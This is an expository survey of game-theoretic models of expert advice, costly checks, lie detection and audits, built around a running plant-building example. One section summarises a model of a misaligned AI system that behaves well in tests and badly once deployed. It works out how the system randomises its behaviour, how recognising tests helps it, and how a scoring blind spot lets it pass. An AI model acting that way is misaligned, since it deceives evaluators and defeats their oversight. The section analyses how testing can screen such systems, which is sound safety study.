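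When the cost rises to 2.5 million, only plants with three or four good attributes are worth building, and checking one of the best attributes lets through too many plants with fewer. She would rather check an attribute that the expert did not name. If it is good, the named ones must be good too, since they are at least as good as it is. But if the expert expected her to do this, he would change which attributes he named, and the equilibrium would break down.

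Ball and Gao show that each top-k equilibrium exists only up to the cost at which the directed check stops being better for her than a random one, so she never does worse in a top-k equilibrium than with a random check. The cost must also be above a minimum, because she must be willing to reject the plant when the attribute she checks is bad.

The expert gains from talking only if the cost is above 1 million and no higher than 2.33 million. Below that range, she would build regardless of what a random check found, so helping her check can only reduce the number of plants she builds. At 0.5 million, for example, if he names the best attribute, she can reject exactly those plants with no good attributes. Above the range, Ball and Gao prove that no equilibrium gives him more than he would get without talking.

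He also has to be vague about how the attributes he names rank. If he ranked them, she might check the weakest, which would give him a reason to misstate the ranking. As with the vague reports in the Crawford–Sobel model, she can believe him about which group the best attributes belong to but not about everything he knows.

One check can separate good proposals from bad ones only to a limited extent, however the expert and the decision maker communicate. An expert whose proposal has j − 1 good attributes can send the same message as one whose proposal has j, and the decision maker will notice only if she checks the attribute in which the two proposals differ. The probability that she accepts a proposal with j − 1 good attributes must therefore be at least (j − 1)/j times the probability that she accepts one with j. For example, if she accepts every plant with two good attributes, she must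 accept at least half of those with one.

So far the cost has been fixed, but if the expert is a seller who sets the price in advance, he may prefer a price at which his advice is useless. In the example with four attributes, he would earn at most 1.4 million on average in a top-k equilibrium, but 1.5 million by charging 3 million and leaving the buyer to check an attribute at random. The buyer would then gain nothing.

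### When one check reveals everything

A single check can do much more if the expert's reward changes gradually with what the principal believes. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, describe a firm that can test a job candidate in either mathematics or coding. The candidate wants the firm to believe that the sum of his two skills, x + y, is as high as possible, perhaps because his salary will depend on that belief.

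The firm asks him to report the share of mathematics in his total skill, p = x/(x + y), where x is his skill in mathematics and y is his skill in coding. It then tests mathematics with probability p and coding with probability 1 − p. If his report is honest, the firm can learn both skills from either test, because it measures one and can calculate the other from p.

He also has no reason to lie. Suppose his skills are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding, so mathematics makes up 0.75 of the total. If he reports that share truthfully, the firm will estimate his total skill at 0.8. If he claims 0.5 instead, the firm will assume that the skill it tests is half of the total, so it will estimate 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.4 after a coding test. The two tests are equally likely, so the average estimate is still 0.8. In general, if his skills are x in mathematics and y in coding, a claim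 of q gives an average estimate of q × x/q + (1 − q) × y/(1 − q), which is always x + y.

Carroll and Egorov show that the firm can learn everything if the candidate's payoff is *submodular* in the skills it believes he has, meaning that a higher belief about one skill adds no more to his payoff when the other skill is high than when it is low. They also show that the firm cannot learn everything if the payoff is strictly *supermodular*, meaning that each skill adds more when the other is high.

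A short argument shows why complementary skills cause trouble. Let V be the candidate's payoff, with V(0, 0) = 0, and suppose the firm does learn everything. When a candidate with skills (x, y) reports truthfully, the firm tests mathematics with some probability p. A candidate with skills (x, 0) could send the same report and would get V(x, y) if the firm tested mathematics. To deter him, V(x, 0) must be at least pV(x, y). To deter a candidate with skills (0, y), V(0, y) must be at least (1 − p)V(x, y). Adding the two gives

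V(x, 0) + V(0, y) ≥ V(x, y).

A strictly supermodular payoff violates this condition. So does the payoff from a job that requires both skills, where V is 1 for candidates who have both and 0 for everyone else. The argument resembles the L-principle, and it explains why one check cannot reveal everything in the build-or-not problem, where the consultant's payoff jumps from nothing to the full contract at the point where the plant becomes worth building.

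The result for submodular payoffs assumes that the firm commits to how it chooses the test and can't manipulate the candidate's reward once it has learned his skills. Carroll and Egorov suggest an interviewer who has to report truthfully to her supervisor. In the plant example, the principal would need to tie the consultant's fee to her estimate of the plant's value and remove his interest in whether she builds it.

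### What people do in the laboratory

Burdea and colleagues tested a version of the build-or-not problem on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and reported them to a receiver. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The sender earned a point if the receiver accepted, and the receiver earned one for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Half of the participants played a version in which the receiver chose which card to see. In the other version, the sender chose. Players kept their roles but met partners at random, so they had little chance to build a reputation.

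In theory, the receiver's best rule in both versions is to accept a hand if at least one card is 7 or higher, which is similar to the bar of 2/3 above. If senders respond in their own best interests, she decides wrongly on 15 of the 81 possible hands, so she is right 81.5% of the time. But both versions have many equilibria, and she does worse in some of them.

When the receivers chose which card to check, they were right 78.2% of the time. Rejecting every hand would have made them right 56.2% of the time, so talk and checking together helped them a lot, but they still fell short of the theoretical best. The shortfall was not due to unusually cunning senders, who told the truth about 92% of good hands and admitted to 19% of bad ones, even though admitting to a bad hand almost always meant rejection. When a bad hand included a card of 7 or higher, the senders most often told the truth about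 the higher card and exaggerated the lower one, as in some of the equilibria that give the receiver her best payoff.

The receivers departed further from the theory. When a sender claimed a good hand with two different values, receivers checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, and none did so every time. They rejected 95% of the hands in which they caught a false claim, but were too willing to accept a low card once it matched the sender's claim. As a result, they accepted 23% of the bad hands with no card of 7 or higher, though the best rule would reject all of them.

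Burdea and colleagues then calculated how other rules would have done against the same senders. One rule was to check a card at random and accept if the sender claimed a good hand and the card was as claimed. It would have been right 79.2% of the time. A second rule was to check the higher claim and accept under the same conditions, but only if the card was also at least 7. It would have been right 84.8% of the time, and the best possible response to each message would have raised this only to 85.3%. The second rule beats the theoretical 81.5% because it also takes advantage of senders who admit to a bad hand or misreport their higher card.

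Senders with bad hands often claimed just enough to qualify. In the version where the receiver chose the card, only 27% of hands were good when the claims added up to exactly 11, compared with 65% when they added up to more. Which card she checked also mattered. When a sender claimed a 9 and a 2, checking the 9 and accepting if it was real would have been right 93% of the time, compared with 44% for the 2.

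Letting the sender choose the card made little difference to the receivers' average success. They were right 76.7% of the time, and the gap of 1.5 percentage points was not statistically significant. Senders showed their higher card in 96% of the cases where they claimed a good hand and the cards differed, so receivers knew how to interpret what they saw. Receivers could interpret the card because they knew the odds of every hand and exactly what the sender wanted. A principal facing a real expert often lacks this information.

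## Costly checks and penalties for false advice

So far, checks have taken the principal no time or money, and an expert who failed one lost only the proposal being checked. In practice checks take both, so she makes them only if she expects to catch lies. How many she catches depends on how often the expert lies, which depends on how often she checks. If her checks deterred every lie, she would have no reason to keep checking, and he would start lying again.

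A small inspection game illustrates the equilibrium. Suppose 70% of the plants the consultant considers are good. The principal gains 1 from building a good plant and loses 1 from building a bad one, and a perfect check costs her 0.1. The consultant gains 1 if she builds, but loses 3 if she catches him recommending a bad plant, perhaps because other clients drop him. He recommends every good plant and chooses how often to recommend a bad one.

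If she checks with probability y, recommending a bad plant gives him (1 − y) − 3y, which is zero when y is 1/4. A check saves her 1 if the plant is bad, so she is indifferent about checking when a recommended plant is bad with probability 0.1. If he recommends a share x of the bad plants, this means

0.3x/(0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.1, which gives x = 7/27, or about 26%.

So in equilibrium she checks 25% of his recommendations, and he recommends 26% of the bad plants. She would stop checking if he lied less often and would check everything if he lied more often.

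She earns 0.62 on average, compared with 0.40 if she could not check and built every plant he recommended. The whole gain comes from deterring false advice. She is indifferent between checking and not checking, so what the checks find is worth no more than they cost.

If she could commit to checking at the same rate, or slightly more often to break the tie, he would never recommend a bad plant and she would earn 0.68. But her checks would then never find a false recommendation, so each time she would rather skip the check and save the 0.1. She needs a way to bind herself to checking, such as a standing contract with an auditor.

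Harsher penalties do not solve this problem. If the consultant lost 9 instead of 3, she would check only 10% of his recommendations, but without commitment he would still recommend 26% of the bad plants and she would still earn 0.62. His rate of lying depends on what a check costs her. If that cost fell to 0.01, he would recommend only 2.4% of the bad plants.

A partial check can also deter lies. With a penalty of 3, if the check catches half of the bad plants and never fails a good one, she has to commit to using it on half of his recommendations. Any detection rate of at least 1/4 is enough to deter every lie at this penalty if she checks often enough. The override inequality took the advice as given, so it would give a value of zero for a check that never fails a proposal. Here such a check is valuable because it deters the consultant from making bad proposals.

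### Checks that show only whether a claim is true

A fact-checker can often show that a claim is false without finding out what is true. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, studies a principal who can check an expert's claim in this way. As in the Crawford–Sobel example, the state is a number between 0 and 1 and her loss is the squared error. The expert claims a particular value for the state, and he wants her action to be as high as possible. She knows what a check would cost her, but he does not. One of Shaver's examples is a politician who explains away a failed policy without knowing which journalists will examine the explanation.

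In any equilibrium where the expert's claims influence the decision maker, the expert tells the truth if the state is above a threshold equal to what he can expect from lying. Below the threshold, he lies by choosing at random among the claims he would truthfully make above it. She checks each of those claims with some probability. If one of them were always true, she would never check it, and he would switch to it whenever he lied.

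Suppose a site should have no plant, a half-size plant or a full-size plant (states 0, 1/2 and 1), each with equal probability, and her checking cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7/18 (about 0.39). In an equilibrium of Shaver's model with these values, the consultant tells the truth about half-size and full-size sites. When a site should have no plant, he is equally likely to call it half-size or full-size. She checks 57% of the full-size claims and 14% of the half-size claims. When she does not check, she builds a plant of size 2/3 after a full-size claim and 1/3 after a half-size claim.

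With a half-size site, he could exaggerate and hope she does not check. But if she catches him, she assumes the site is worthless and builds nothing. Exaggerating gets him a plant of 0.29 on average and the truth gets him 0.36, so he tells the truth. Shaver calls this the deterrence effect of checking, as opposed to the informational effect of what a check reveals. Together the two effects reduce her expected loss, including the cost of checking, from 0.167 to 0.105. A little under half of the improvement comes from his claims alone, which are informative only because he expects her to check sometimes.

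Shaver shows that deterrence can make checks more informative, even though it leaves fewer lies to find. If the middle state is 0.4 instead of 1/2, there is a range of checking costs with two equilibria. In the one with deterrence, the consultant tells the truth about middling sites, and in the other he calls them full-size. Near the top of that range, a check reduces her expected squared error by about 0.167 with deterrence and 0.142 without it. With deterrence, the consultant lies only about worthless sites, so exposing a lie changes her estimate by more.

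Lowering the cost of checking does not stop the consultant from lying in this model. As the cost approaches zero, the client checks almost every claim, but a consultant with a worthless site still lies because she builds nothing whether he admits the truth or gets caught. In the inspection game, by contrast, he risked a penalty for lying.

### When detection does not depend on suspicion

The circularity disappears if lies can be exposed without the principal deciding to check. Shaver contrasts his model with one by Dziuda and Salas (2018), in which the principal learns with a fixed probability whether a message is true. In their model, experts in some intermediate states make claims that nobody imitates, because the chance of exposure remains even when the principal has no reason to doubt a claim.

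*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that when the two parties' interests are close, automatic detection can make the expert reveal everything, even if it catches fewer than half of his lies. Without detection, the consultant who wants a plant 0.1 larger than the principal's ideal could credibly say only "small" or "large". Now suppose the principal detects 10% of false reports and believes the rest. If she detects a false report of 1/2 or less, she builds the largest possible plant, and if she detects one above 1/2, she builds nothing. Any lie then gives the consultant an expected loss of at least 0.0225, compared with 0.01 for the truth, so he reports the exact state.

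The weak point is that she responds to a false low report by building the largest plant, which makes sense only if she believes the site warrants one. Nobody lies in this equilibrium, so she never learns whether that belief is right.

Lie detection may also fail to help the decision-maker. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, by Ederer and Min (2022), considers an expert who can commit in advance to how often he will lie. As detection improves, he lies more, which cancels the benefit to her while detection is weak. Suppose 30% of plants are good and she builds a recommended plant whenever it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without detection, the expert recommends all of the good plants and 43% of the bad ones. If she detects half of his lies, he recommends 86% of the bad ones, and she builds just as many of them as before because she rejects only the half she detects. Detection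 starts to help her only when she catches more than 57% of his lies.

A principal who pays for each check may never check some claims. Sadakane and Tam, in *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2023), assume that the expert knows what a check costs the principal and can make vague claims. In the equilibrium that is best for her, experts in the highest states make precise, true claims, experts in the lowest states imitate them, and she inspects these claims at random. Experts in the middle states make a vague claim that she never inspects. According to Shaver, this equilibrium relies on her assuming the worst about anyone who makes an unexpected claim, whereas in his model she believes such claims. He adds that in Sadakane and Tam's equilibrium the cost of inspection cancels out the value of what she learns, as in the inspection game. When her cost is private and varies, she checks only when it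 is low, so she also gains from the information.

### Errors that come to light later

A principal who cannot check advice before acting on it may still see the outcome. *Keeping Experts Honest* (Fonseca, 2023) considers a funding agency that takes advice from one reviewer on a long series of projects. The agency gains 1 from funding a good project and loses 1 from funding a bad one. The reviewer sees an imperfect signal of each project's quality and is biased towards funding. The agency cannot pay him for accuracy, but it can commit to how it will treat his future recommendations.

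Under Fonseca's rule, the agency follows every recommendation until a funded project turns out to be bad. Then, with a probability just high enough to make the reviewer report honestly, it dismisses him permanently and funds nothing more.

Suppose half of the projects are good, the expert's signal is right 80% of the time, he cares only about getting projects funded, and each party values a payoff in the next period at 90% of the same payoff now. The agency then has to dismiss him after 37% of the funded projects that turn out to be bad. His chance of being dismissed is 30% (0.8 × 0.37) if he recommends a project despite a bad signal, compared with 7% if the signal is good.

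The reviewer never lies under this rule, so any reviewer the agency dismisses was honest but unlucky. Dismissal comes after 27 projects on average. The agency knows he was honest when it dismisses him, so it must commit to the rule in advance. It earns 0.225 per project, compared with 0.30 if it could see his signals itself. Fonseca shows that no rule can achieve 0.30 when signals are imperfect and the reviewer is biased enough to lie without a penalty.

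Fonseca also claims that no other rule does better if both parties are patient enough. This seems too strong. In the example, the rule earns 0.225 however patient they are. The agency could instead give the reviewer a budget of recommendations, with interest on the unspent part, so that he gains nothing by using it early and has no reason to spend it on a project with a bad signal. If the parties value the next period at 99% of the present one, such a budget would earn the agency about 0.28. The agency would lose out only after a long run of good signals had exhausted the budget or a long run of bad signals had filled it to its limit.

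In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) studies an expert who may also neglect to find out the facts. One example is a visa officer on a fixed wage who dislikes reviewing files and is biased towards one decision. The immigration authority can pay to audit a decision, which shows whether he reviewed the file and what he found. It can also lighten his workload or dismiss him.

In equilibrium, the officer complies whenever the authority expects him to work, so audits never uncover anything. The authority still carries them out because the officer can see whether it audits when it is supposed to. If it skipped an audit, he would stop working and it would have to dismiss him. As long as the authority values the future of the relationship more than an audit costs, its threat to audit is credible without commitment. A principal who deals with an expert only once doesn't have this incentive to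 audit.

The prospect of lighter work reduces how often the authority needs to audit. Consider an officer with no bias, a wage of 1 per period and an effort cost of 0.5, who values the next period at 90% of the present one. If he has to work forever, his job is worth 5 to him, and the authority has to audit 11.1% of his decisions to keep him working. If the authority can instead commit to excusing him from all work after he passes three audits, the job is worth more to him at every stage, so he has more to lose by shirking. The chance that each decision is audited can then fall to 9.7% until he passes the first audit, 8.3% until he passes the second and 5.6% until he passes the third.

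Ahmadzadeh proves that the authority should always use some reward of this kind, however little audits cost and however much it loses when the officer shirks. Requiring more audits before the reward lets the authority save on each audit and delays the cost of the reward. If the authority cannot commit to its future actions, it can only let the officer work less often. It cannot promise to excuse him permanently, because it would rather dismiss an officer who no longer works.

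If the officer is biased, the authority audits the decision he favours more often than the other. As it comes to trust him, it may stop auditing the other decision. It can then no longer widen the gap between the two audit rates, so it also lowers his standing each time he makes the favoured decision without being audited. If his expected gain from the favoured decision exceeds his cost of effort, the authority is certain to dismiss him eventually, even though he has always complied. As in Fonseca's model, an honest expert can lose his position because the facts happened to support the answer he wanted.

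### Getting an expert to admit that he does not know

An expert who wants to look competent may mislead the principal even if he has no interest in her decision. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) study experts who guess when they should admit ignorance. Competent experts learn either the answer or that the question is unanswerable, while incompetent experts learn neither. The principal would make a better decision if experts without an answer said so.

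Checking whether the answer was right does not make experts admit ignorance. Suppose half of experts are competent, 30% of questions are answerable, and the more likely of two answers is right 60% of the time. If the principal expects experts to be honest, she will think an expert who admits ignorance is competent with probability 0.41, because even competent experts can't answer most questions. If he guesses the more likely answer instead, he will be right 60% of the time, and she will then be sure he is competent. If he is wrong, she will learn only that he did not know, so her estimate will still be at least 0.41. Her average estimate is therefore at least 0.76 if he guesses, compared with 0.41 if he admits ignorance.

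This argument depends on how she interprets a wrong answer. Competent and incompetent experts who don't know the answer have the same reasons to guess, so Backus and Little assume that she cannot treat a wrong guess as a special sign of incompetence. Without this assumption, the fear of being wrong could sometimes keep experts honest. The result also requires the expert to have little or no stake in the decision itself.

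Checking whether the question was answerable works better because competent experts already know what the check will show. A competent expert who sees that the data cannot support a forecast can say so and expect the check to confirm it. An incompetent expert who says this risks exposure if the question turns out to be answerable. In the example, admitting ignorance gives the incompetent expert an average reputation of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while guessing gives him at most 0.30, since the check exposes any guess at an unanswerable question. If experts also care slightly about the decision, everyone can be honest. If 60% of questions were answerable, competent experts would still admit ignorance whenever they had no answer, but incompetent ones would do so only 20% of the time.

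A second economist could therefore be useful to the head of the company even if he didn't know future demand, because he could tell her whether the consultant's data were good enough to support any forecast. Backus and Little suggest that this is why firms have experts manage other experts.

### Testing an AI system that cannot tell a test from real use

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what a principal can learn from testing an AI system when she cannot punish it or restrict what it does once she deploys it. An aligned system always wants to take the good action. A misaligned one wants to take the bad action, but only in real use, because nothing is at stake for it in a test. If it can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, so the tests don't show her whether a system is aligned.

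One proposal is to make the tests look like the real task and reset the system's memory after each one. A misaligned system then has to follow the same strategy in tests and in real use. If it always takes the bad action, the deployer never deploys it. If it always takes the good action, it is deployed but never achieves its own goal. Its best strategy is to take the good action with some probability γ, which gives it a chance of passing the tests.

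Suppose it gains R from the bad action in real use, loses 1 from the good action there, and gets 0 if she does not deploy it. If she deploys it only after N good results, it chooses γ to maximise γᴺ[(1 − γ)R − γ], which gives

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1 and a single test, it behaves well 25% of the time and passes 25% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well in 45% of them but passes all ten only 0.04% of the time.

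The principal can screen systems this way without commitment. A long run of good results convinces her that the system is aligned, so she wants to deploy it, and a single bad result proves that it is misaligned. She does need commitment if she also wants to benefit from misaligned systems. A system with R = 9 would be willing to behave well almost 90% of the time in exchange for deployment, and she might find that acceptable. But if she were willing to deploy a system she knew to be misaligned, it would have no reason to behave well.

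She could also let the system remember everything and keep the number of tests random. Chen and colleagues show that this works just as well with commitment but fails completely without it, because the system would behave badly in the last possible round, which it knows must be real. She would foresee this, and she would learn nothing about whether the system was aligned from seeing it pass the earlier tests.

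In practice, an AI system may pick up hints about whether a task is real or a test. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still screen out misaligned systems if the principal can commit to her rule and every hint the system might see in real use also appears in some minimum share of tests. Deployment is worthwhile for a misaligned system only if it misbehaves often enough after at least one of those hints, so with enough tests it will eventually misbehave during a test.

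How often a system recognises tests therefore matters less than whether any tests look exactly like real use. Suppose a misaligned system with R = 1 recognises 99% of tests, and the other 1% look exactly like real use. If she runs 100 tests, the system's best strategy is to misbehave whenever a task looks real, and it passes all of them 37% of the time. With 1,000 tests, it behaves more cautiously but passes all of them only about 0.2% of the time. If it recognises every test, it always passes, regardless of the number of tests.

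These figures also assume that she recognises bad behaviour whenever a test brings it out. If she noticed it only half the time, the system would have about a 3% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If her scoring always missed one kind of bad behaviour, the system could pass every test by misbehaving only in that way.

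## When the principal's own information serves as the check

Sometimes the head of the company cannot test any of the consultant's claims but knows something related to them. For example, she may be able to see whether a similar plant nearby is thriving. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, asks when a principal in this position gains from consulting the expert.

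In Silva's model, the plant is worth θ to the principal. If she builds it with probability x, she gets θx on average and the consultant gets x. The consultant's information v determines the plant's expected value, and a site is good if this value is positive and bad otherwise. The principal sees a signal s with probability p(s|v). The signal adds nothing to what the consultant already knows about the plant's value, and he must report before he learns s. She can commit to any rule that turns his report and her signal into a decision.

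### When a better signal always points the same way

Silva calls the signal *ordered* if its possible values can form a single list such that, for every good type of site g and every bad type b, the ratio

p(s|g) / p(s|b)

never falls as s moves up the list. If the signal is ordered, the consultant's advice is worth nothing to her, whatever her initial beliefs. She should build when her signal alone makes the expected value positive, and she need not ask him.

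To see why, take any rule that responds to his reports. For each good type, replace it with a cut-off, so that she builds if the signal is high enough on the list. She sets the cut-off to keep this type's overall chance of getting the plant the same. High signals favour good sites over bad ones, so the change cannot help a consultant with a bad site. The reports now differ only in their cut-offs, so every consultant will choose the lowest one, which she could have applied without asking.

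Silva's three-type example shows what changes when the signal is not ordered. Two kinds of site are good, worth 2 and 1, and one is bad, worth −1. Suppose the first kind is good because demand is strong across the region, and the second because the nearby plant is losing customers that a new plant could win. The table fills in the probabilities that Silva leaves open.

| Site | Value | Initial probability | Chance that the nearby plant is thriving |
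|---|---|---|---|
| Strong regional demand | 2 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Customers leaving a rival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

On her own, she builds only if the nearby plant is thriving, which earns her 0.45 + 0.02 − 0.30 = 0.17 on average. Under this rule, she turns down most sites of the second kind.

Suppose she offers the consultant a trade in which he gives up a chance ε of getting the plant when the neighbour is thriving, in return for a chance δ when it is struggling. Let α be the probability of a thriving neighbour for the second kind of site and β for a bad one. A consultant with a bad site gains nothing from the trade if δ/ε is at most β/(1 − β), and one with the second kind of site gains if δ/ε is above α/(1 − α). A trade can therefore attract the second consultant without attracting the first only if α is below β. If α were 0.6, the signal would be ordered, and any trade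 that attracted consultants with the second kind of site would also attract those with bad sites.

With the numbers in the table, she can let him choose between "build if the neighbour is thriving" and "build if it is struggling". The second kind of site now gets the plant 80% of the time instead of 20%, while a bad site still gets it half the time. Her average payoff rises to 0.23, the most any rule can achieve here, though she would earn 0.70 if she knew the type of site.

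She does not need to commit to this rule. A consultant with a bad site is indifferent between the two options. If he chooses the second one between 7% and 27% of the time, she will want to follow the rule whichever he chooses. Silva cites a result by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman that implies commitment is unnecessary in the model as a whole.

Advice may not help even when the signal is not ordered. It does help if she would build after some signal s′ but not after another signal s″, and the ratio of the probability of s″ to that of s′ is higher for some good type than for every bad type. The consultant must also be unsure which signal she has seen. If he knew it before speaking, he would choose the report that got the plant built, and his advice would again be worthless.

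The result for ordered signals also depends on there being only two options, or on both parties being indifferent to risk. Suppose the plant can be any size up to 1 and the consultant values a plant of size x at √x. If he would get a full-size plant on a bad site half of the time, he would be just as happy with a guaranteed plant of size 0.25. The principal can offer him the smaller plant for admitting that the site is bad, which halves her expected loss on such sites. She has to commit to the offer, because once he admits the site is bad, she would rather build nothing.

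### Letting the expert choose how she judges him

Silva finds that an ordered signal is unlikely when quality has several dimensions. Suppose demand and the grid are each independently strong with probability 1/4. A strong aspect adds 2 to the plant's value and a weak one subtracts 1, so only sites with two weak aspects are bad. The principal receives a grade for each aspect. Strong aspects are graded excellent 60% of the time, fair 35% and poor 5%. Weak aspects are graded excellent 20% of the time, fair 40% and poor 40%.

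If she relies on the grades alone, she should build when one grade is excellent and the other is at least fair. She then accepts 78% of sites with two strong aspects, 43% of those with one, and 20% of those with none.

Now suppose the consultant may instead name one aspect, and she will build if its grade is excellent, whatever the other grade is. A site with one strong aspect then has a 60% chance of being built. A consultant whose site has two strong aspects still chooses the original rule, and a bad site has a 20% chance under either rule. Her average payoff rises from 0.13 to 0.20.

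His choice is informative because a consultant who asks her to judge the site by its demand has in effect admitted that the grid is weak. She then learns nothing new from a poor grade for the grid, so she is right to disregard it. His advice helps her interpret the two grades she sees, whereas it helped her choose which attribute to inspect when she could inspect only one.

Silva applies the same argument to companies that ask workers to assess themselves. If a job requires a single ability and better workers tend to have better records, every worker will claim to be good, so the company should look only at the record. If there are several ways to be good at the job, a worker's account of his relative strengths can be useful. Silva's proof assumes that excellence in any one skill makes a worker worth promoting, so it does not cover jobs that require every skill.

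Advice can also help when quality has only one dimension. In another of Silva's applications, a buyer's signal shows a product's true quality with probability λ and is equally likely to show each of the wrong ones. Suppose a plant will lose 3 with probability 0.7 or earn 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.1 each. A surveyor reports the correct figure 70% of the time and each wrong figure 10% of the time. If the principal relies on the surveyor alone, she should build only if he reports 3, and she earns 0.03 on average.

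She does much better, averaging 0.21, if the consultant must first announce a figure and she builds only if the surveyor's figure matches it. A consultant with a good site tells the truth, since that gives him a 70% chance of a match and any exaggeration gives him 10%. A consultant with a bad site has only a 10% chance whichever profit he announces. The signal is not ordered, because a report of 1 is the best evidence for a site that will earn 1, while a report of 3 is the best evidence for a site that will earn 3. Unlike the lie detectors of the previous section, this check fails some true claims, and here it rejects 30% of the good sites.

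In Silva's third application, an author knows which of a journal's referees is competent to judge his article. The other referees' opinions are unrelated to its quality. Suppose there are two referees, half of the articles are good, and the editor gains 1 from accepting a good article and loses 1 from accepting a bad one. The competent referee approves 80% of good articles and 20% of bad ones, and the other approves 20% of all articles. Without advice, the editor should accept an article if either referee approves, which gives her an average payoff of 0.24. If the author names a referee and she follows that referee alone, her average payoff is 0.30.

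This works only because the incompetent referee is so strict. If he approved half of all articles, authors of bad articles would name him. Silva's condition for the rule to be optimal is that even the author of the worst article prefers the competent referee, which seems demanding.

### When her information matters for the decision itself

In Silva's model, the principal's signal is useful only as a check on the consultant. *Allocation With Correlated Information* (Kattwinkel, 2020) studies a principal who knows the cost of giving an agent what he wants, while the agent knows how much it is worth. The cost may be related to the value, so knowing the cost helps her judge his claim, but she would need to know it even if she trusted him completely.

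Kattwinkel finds that the principal should decide on cost alone if cost and value are negatively correlated. If they are positively correlated, she should use the agent's report, even though this correlation is of the regular kind that makes advice worthless in Silva's model. Using the report means turning down some of her best opportunities.

Suppose a plant is worth 2 or 6 with equal probability and costs 1 or 5. The cost is 1 for 80% of the low-value plants and 20% of the high-value ones. Without advice, the principal builds every plant and earns 1.0 on average. With full information, she would reject only the low-value plants that cost 5 and earn 1.3 on average.

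If she trusted the consultant, he would always report a high value. Under her best rule, she builds after a low report only if the cost is low. After a high report, she always builds if the cost is high, but only three-quarters of the time if it is low. A consultant with a low-value plant then has an 80% chance of getting it built whether he lies or tells the truth. She earns 1.175.

A high report with a low cost would earn the principal 5 if the report were true, but it is also what she would usually see after a lie. By sometimes rejecting this combination, she hurts liars more than honest consultants, whose high reports seldom coincide with a low cost. She has to commit to this rule because consultants report honestly under it, so she regrets every such rejection. Silva traces the difference between the two models to the assumption that the expert already knows everything the principal's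 signal reveals about the value of the decision, which does not hold in Kattwinkel's model.

These rules all rely on the expert not knowing what the principal has seen. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, show that keeping her signal secret gains her nothing if she can also pay to verify the expert's information. Her best rule is then to grant his wish if her signal is favourable enough. Otherwise she refuses unless he appeals, and she verifies every appeal.

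### When an informed principal gets worse advice

In Silva's model, the principal's signal cannot hurt her, because the consultant's advice would be worthless without it. She has more to lose when their interests are closer and she could learn from his words alone. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) adds a private signal to the Crawford–Sobel model.

In the introductory example, the best size for a plant is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert wants it to be 1/3 larger. When the principal has no signal of her own, the expert can credibly tell her whether the best size is 0. If it is 0 and he says it isn't, she will build a plant of size 3/4, which is further from the 1/3 he wants than no plant at all. The principal's expected squared error is 1/24, or about 0.042.

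Now suppose she has a signal that shows the right size 70% of the time and is otherwise usually close. If the best size is 0 and the expert exaggerates, her signal will lead her to lower her choice to 0.5 or 0.65. His expected loss is then 0.05, compared with 0.11 if he tells the truth, so he exaggerates and his advice becomes worthless. With only the signal to rely on, her expected error rises to 6/85, or about 0.071. She would be better off if she could commit not to look at the signal, but once he has spoken, she always gains by looking.

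Moreno de Barreda separates two effects. The *information effect* makes vague reports more attractive to the expert, because the principal relies more on her signal after a vague report, which moves her action closer to the truth. The *risk effect* makes them less attractive, because they also make her action harder to predict and the expert dislikes risk. Moreno de Barreda proves two results for the case where both parties' losses are quadratic, the best size is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the signal's errors are symmetric. For any given signal, the information effect is strong enough to end all communication when the bias is above some level lower than 1/4, the point at which communication ends without a signal. The effect is also strong enough to do so for any given bias if the signal is precise enough.

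Less communication does not always leave the principal worse off, and when it does, the harm may be small. With a bias of 0.05 and a normally distributed signal with a standard deviation of 0.3, her expected loss rises only from 0.0159 to 0.0162. If the standard deviation is below about 0.17, the signal helps her more than the advice it displaces would have. She also loses no advice if the expert's bias is so large that he would have told her nothing anyway. If he is very averse to risk, the signal can even lead him to reveal more.

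If the principal has to pay for the signal and buys it only after a vague report, the expert has a further reason to be vague. Moreno de Barreda shows that for biases between 1/12 and 1/4, some costs lead to less communication than a free signal would.

Other models give more favourable results. Moreno de Barreda cites work by Lai in which the principal knows whether the state lies above or below a cut-off that only she knows. The expert tells her less, but she still gains overall. Moreno de Barreda also cites models by Watson and Olszewski in which the principal's information encourages the expert to be honest, either because it complements what he knows or because he wants to appear honest and she can cross-check him. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves, for a class of games, that learning more before the exchange never hurts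 the principal if there are only two states, or three states and two actions. This assumes that the parties play the equilibrium that is best for her. Moreno de Barreda's example has three states but a continuous range of actions, so the result does not cover it.

### Cancelling after bad news

Information that arrives after the principal acts can also distort the expert's advice. Liu and Sanyal (2012), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, study a government that starts a reform on an expert's recommendation and may cancel it if early news is bad. The expert cares only about appearing competent. Competent experts know whether the reform will succeed, while weak ones have an imperfect signal, and each expert knows which kind he is. The government learns whether the reform succeeds only by completing it.

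In the plant example, suppose success and failure are equally likely. Success brings in 1, failure costs 0.5, and starting construction costs a further 0.6 that the principal cannot recover. Suppose also that 45% of experts are competent, and that a weak expert's signal is right 52% of the time. If the principal completes every plant she starts, a weak expert with an unfavourable signal always advises against building. Even with a favourable signal, he recommends building only 62% of the time, because a failure would expose him and nobody can prove him wrong if she does not build.

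Now suppose early news is always bad for a plant that will fail and is good for 87% of those that will succeed. The principal will cancel the plant after bad news. A mistaken recommendation is then less risky for a weak expert, because she cannot tell whether his advice or the news was wrong. He recommends the plant 80% of the time when his signal is favourable, and her average payoff falls from 0.035 to 0.028.

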